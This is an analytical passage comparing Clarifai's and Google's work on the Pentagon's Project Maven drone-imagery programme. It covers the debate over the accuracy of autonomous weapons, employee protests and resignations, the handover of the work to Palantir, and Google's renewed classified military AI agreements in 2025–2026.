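Zeiler mainly argued that better technology would spare civilians by making weapons more accurate. He added that the target would often be a bridge or a weapons cache with nobody near it. Ben Shneiderman, a University of Maryland computer scientist, had serious ethical concerns about Maven but agreed in the KQED story that computer vision could be more accurate than people, who might miss or misunderstand something.

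O'Sullivan called this "a faith-based argument" when Angwin put it to her. She had seen no evidence that computers were better than people at recognising human qualities, and she pointed out that nobody can read intent from a person's appearance. Drone images of people were also small and very low-resolution. In her ACLU article she noted that the best software could find a person in a video but could not tell whether the enemy had forced that person to help. Maven's first detections were also often wrong, which did not help Zeiler's case.

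She also argued that scale could cancel out any gain in accuracy, since armies would send autonomous drones in swarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that crews who approve each attack carry out 100 strikes and hit the wrong target in 10. Autonomous drones with half that error rate would hit 50 wrong targets if they carried out 1,000 strikes. That increase in strikes is a guess, but Zeiler's argument relies on the number staying about the same.

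The accuracy argument is a fair defence of Maven as Clarifai described it in 2018, but it has a further problem as a defence of autonomous weapons. If software finds targets better than people do, a commander can use it and still approve each strike. The military reasons for removing the person are different, and O'Sullivan set them out for the ACLU. A remote pilot can lose the video feed at the critical moment, and an enemy can jam the signal. A self-contained drone could carry on, but it might also be impossible to call off.

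Zeiler also argued that countries like China were already building such weapons and that the United States needed to step up. O'Sullivan accepted that Russia and China were working on the technology, so they disagreed mainly about how to respond. She wanted an international ban like those on chemical and biological weapons. Conn reported that 26 countries, including China, had announced support for some type of ban by April 2018. China's stated support is in some tension with Zeiler's account, although a government can publicly support a ban while continuing its research.

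A rival's weapons programme may be a good reason for a government to want the technology, but it is a weaker reason for one company to supply it when several others do similar work for the Pentagon. The presence of those other companies also limits what Clarifai could have achieved by refusing, which may be why O'Sullivan campaigned for a treaty after she left. In 2021 she told Angwin that eight years of talks at the United Nations had produced very little, and that Russia, China and the United States were among the countries blocking progress.

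## How Clarifai's case compares with Google's withdrawal

Google joined Maven in September 2017, shortly after Clarifai, and worked under the same main contractor, ECS Federal. About halfway through its 18-month contract, after thousands of employees had protested, Google announced that it would not seek another.

Google at first described its part as modest. A spokesperson told Conger and Cameron, in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, that the company was providing tools from TensorFlow, its free machine-learning software, to help recognise objects in unclassified data "for non-offensive uses only". The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) describes a much closer collaboration. In October 2017 a Google team visited an Air Force base to meet the analysts who would test its software, and its engineers were working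 on the user interface as well as on detection, classification and limited tracking. Katrina Manson told Hendrix that Maven's chief, Drew Cukor, hoped the result would be "a kind of Google Earth for war". Google's statement about TensorFlow may have been accurate, but it left out the work of adapting the tools, as did Zeiler's remark that Maven used the standard version of Clarifai's software.

Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, told employees that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. In a September 2017 email, Aileen Black of Google's defence sales team put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months, of a total of $25 million to $30 million. She also wrote that spending was "budgeted at 250 M per year" as the programme grew. The Intercept read this figure as Google's expected revenue, but it could equally be the Pentagon's budget for all of Maven. Google was also interested in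 a planned Pentagon cloud contract worth $10 billion over ten years, and Black called the military's fast-tracking of Google's security certification "priceless".

If Black's figure and Amy Liu's are both right, Maven paid Google about $830,000 a month and Clarifai nearly $1.2 million, so Clarifai was evidently not a junior partner, at least on price. Neither figure comes from a published contract, and the two companies may have supplied different things.

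### The protest at Google

News of the project spread on an internal Google mailing list in late February 2018, and Gizmodo reported it on 6 March. Employees then wrote an open letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to pull out of Maven and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. The New York Times reported more than 3,100 signatures in April. By June there were more than 4,000, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The Intercept (2018) reported that more than 700 academics signed a separate letter.

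Greene defended the contract at a company meeting and later helped host debates with speakers on both sides. A Google spokesman argued that most people had signed before the company could explain itself (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *'The business of war'*), but hundreds more signed afterwards. About a dozen employees resigned. Some of them told Gizmodo (2018) that executives had become less open about controversial decisions and less willing to listen. Former Clarifai employees made similar complaints about Zeiler.

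On 1 June 2018 Greene told her staff that the contract would lapse in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven". Wakabayashi and Shane (2018), in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*, reported that Google hoped this would prevent a rebellion. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) reproduces what three sources told Gizmodo, that Greene said Google would not choose Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company.

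Later that month Google published AI principles in which it promised not to build weapons, other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated "internationally accepted norms". It said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. These rules might not have excluded Maven, because Google could have argued that the main purpose of its software was to sort images, so the decision to leave the programme was a separate and firmer commitment.

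Google's exit was also incomplete. In early 2019 its senior vice president Kent Walker confirmed in an email obtained by The Intercept (2019) that the image-recognition contract would end. He added that an unnamed technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers, so Google might still rent out computers for the project.

Official records add almost nothing to this account. The Intercept (2019) reported that, in response to its request, the Pentagon found 5,000 pages about Google's work on Maven and withheld them all. Even so, Google's case is better documented than Clarifai's because Google employees leaked messages that managers had written at the time.

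### The two companies side by side

| | Clarifai | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce in 2018 | About 100 | About 85,000, including the rest of its parent company, Alphabet |
| Reported value of first contract | $7 million for six months | $15 million for 18 months |
| Weight in the business | Larger than any commercial deal | Small, but a possible route to much larger Pentagon contracts |
| How most staff found out | Gradually, from colleagues and their own searches | From an internal mailing list, about a week before the press |
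| Known objectors | Two transfers and at least three resignations, which may overlap | More than 4,000 signatures and about a dozen resignations |
| Main form of protest | Individual departures and one letter to the whole staff | A mass petition, resignations and leaks |
| Management's answer | Defended the work throughout | Defended the work for three months, then gave way |
| Outcome | Continued on Maven and took on more military work | Let the contract lapse in March 2019 |

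Google's protest involved far more people than Clarifai's, but not a much larger share of the staff. About one in twenty Google employees signed the letter, and roughly one in 7,000 resigned. Clarifai lost at least three people out of about a hundred. Resigning is a much bigger step than signing a letter, so opposition at Clarifai may have been just as widespread as at Google. But three people leaving a start-up one at a time attract far less attention than a letter with 4,000 signatures that makes international news.

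### Secrecy at both companies

Clarifai covered its glass doors to keep its Maven work secret, and Google kept its own part in the project quiet for about five months. Google's contract barred press releases without mutual consent, and Black wrote that the Defense Department would "not say anything about Google without our approval". Fei-Fei Li, Google Cloud's head scientist, warned colleagues that the story would be "red meat to the media". Most Google employees learned of the project only when word of it got out.

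Some of the people who helped build Google's software knew even less. The Intercept reported in 2019 that Google had sent images to CrowdFlower, later called Figure Eight, in October 2017. The company split the labelling of buildings, trees and other objects into very small tasks for a large pool of online workers worldwide. Sites of this kind paid as little as $1 an hour. Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed its role in Maven and said the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military.

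Pleskow said this was normal because most customers chose to remain anonymous, and former workers agreed. So the arrangement is not evidence that Google concealed Maven from them in particular, but it does show how easily a company can get military work done by people who have no chance to object. Pleskow had heard of no complaints from the workers after the story broke, but they may never have found out that they had taken part. They worked alone, whereas Clarifai's project team shared a room and Google's employees had mailing lists.

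### Why Clarifai stayed and Google left

The companies differed most clearly in how much they needed Maven. It was worth more to Clarifai than any commercial contract, while Google could easily absorb the loss of $15 million and kept competing for the Pentagon's cloud contract after announcing its exit from Maven. The claim that money decided the matter at Clarifai is still an inference, because Zeiler denied that the company depended on Maven.

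Zeiler's convictions are also well documented, and his board does not seem to have pressured him. Matt Murphy, an investor on the board, told Bloomberg that the new focus was good "from a patriotic standpoint". But Zeiler's beliefs and his company's interests aligned, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

Google's managers had defended Maven too, and apparently changed their minds because of the damage to the company's reputation, an explanation that Greene's reported remarks directly support. One of the employees who resigned told Gizmodo that Google was not "this little machine-learning startup that's trying to find clients", and that staying out of such work made sense for its reputation. Clarifai in 2017 could fairly be described as such a startup. Few members of the public had heard of it, and its new government customers were unlikely to mind its work on Maven.

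All Clarifai employees had signed confidentiality agreements, which probably delayed any protest but don't fully explain the difference from Google. Zeiler publicly confirmed the company's role on 13 June 2018, less than two weeks after Google's employees had won, yet no mass petition is known to have followed in the seven months before Liz O'Sullivan's letter.

Clarifai's culture and size may explain why its employees, unlike Google's, did not circulate a petition. Google had long encouraged its staff to speak out. They had circulated petitions on other subjects and, in 2015, helped reverse a ban on sexually explicit material on the company's blogging service. Clarifai had no known tradition of employee protest. It was also so small that the chief executive could have known everyone who signed, and only about ten people worked on Maven, separately from the rest of the staff. These are reasonable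 explanations, but no Clarifai employee has publicly confirmed them. The two companies differed in so many ways that comparing them cannot isolate any one cause.

### Where the work went

Sean Alger, who ran Clarifai's government business, told Bloomberg that Google was one of his largest competitors and that he imagined its departure from a market "only increases my chances of success". Clarifai did win more Maven work, including the $25.2 million in subawards that Jack Poulson found, but nothing in the records links those awards to Google's exit.

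Larger companies also took on Maven work. Microsoft's subcontracts under ECS Federal began in 2019 and Amazon's in 2020, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft, Amazon Win Project Maven Contracts*. Poulson said that the Pentagon had asked both companies for technology similar to what Google was supposed to create. But Amazon's cloud business already had some Maven work in 2017, according to the leaked Google emails, so Amazon was not simply a replacement for Google.

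The military also had other sources of object detection. *How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets* describes a 2016 Air Force contract with Kitware, a New York software company, to analyse satellite images. A second contract in 2018 also covered sensors on aircraft. Google could not have kept this technology from the Pentagon by refusing to supply it.

The user interface was harder to replace. Manson told Hendrix that Cukor saw Google as "the global A team". He had wanted to work with its research labs, DeepMind and Google Brain, but settled for the cloud division when he couldn't get them. After Google decided to leave, he contacted Aki Jain, an early engineer at Palantir, and flew out to make his case. Palantir was reluctant at first because it wanted to analyse the data, not just build a "fancy user interface". Cukor persuaded the company, and over six months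 Palantir and several competitors developed pilots for what became the Maven Smart System.

Palantir probably had an advantage in the competition. Manson found that Cukor had always expected it to win and spent hours at its offices on Friday nights. Some people accused him of favouring the company. He denied it, and Manson understands that no complaint was ever upheld. Palantir reportedly earned little from the project at first but gained a stronger position inside the Pentagon.

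The claim that Google's withdrawal only moved the work elsewhere is largely right. The programme had to find and test a replacement for its preferred supplier, but Google gave nine months' notice, kept working during that time and helped with the handover. There is no public estimate of how long the change delayed Maven. The software's poor performance in its early years is weak evidence of a delay, because the first trials went badly while Google was still on the programme.

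Google's withdrawal changed who shaped the programme. Palantir, which didn't share Google's doubts about military work, built the platform that American forces later used in the war with Iran. A Google version might have come with more restrictions, or employees might have stopped it later, with greater harm to the Pentagon. But Cukor wanted much the same targeting map from either company.

### Google's return to military AI

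The change at Google lasted longer, though the company never completely broke with the military. In February 2025, nearly seven years after publishing its principles, Google removed the promises about weapons and surveillance. The new version instead calls for "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should help support national security.

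In April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked CEO Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified AI work with the Pentagon, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026). Google signed an agreement anyway. On 1 May, the Pentagon listed Google among eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

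Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the agreement lets the military use Google's Gemini models for "any lawful purpose". The agreement states that the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, said that Google would also have to remove technical safeguards that blocked a lawful use. Google told the BBC that it reviews such contracts against its AI principles and acceptable-use policy, according to 王 (2026), who summarises the BBC's report in Chinese in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*.

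Employees had less influence than in 2018. The letter eventually drew about a thousand signatures, a quarter of the earlier total, and management told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, said layoffs had weakened employees' position. She added that after Maven the company had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. A current DeepMind researcher gave a similar account and said many colleagues did not know about the deal because Google had never clearly announced it. The drop in signatures is therefore poor evidence that more employees approved.

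Refusing had also become riskier. Several competitors had accepted similar terms. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic, an AI company that refused them, a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic was challenging the label in court.

Resignations continued through the year. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins 2026) reports that a Google director left in June over the Pentagon contracts. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, research scientist Alex Turner describes a long and unsuccessful effort to stop the deal from inside. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, resigned in October over the company's military contracts with the United States and Israel, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle 2026). Her protest helped force Google to reverse its position on gagging former staff, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech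 Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese 2026), but employees did not get a contract ended.

In the 2026 dispute, Google's managers did not give way, even though the company still had a huge workforce and faced an open letter and public resignations. This suggests that a larger protest at Clarifai might also have failed, since Zeiler believed in the work and had more to lose by giving it up.
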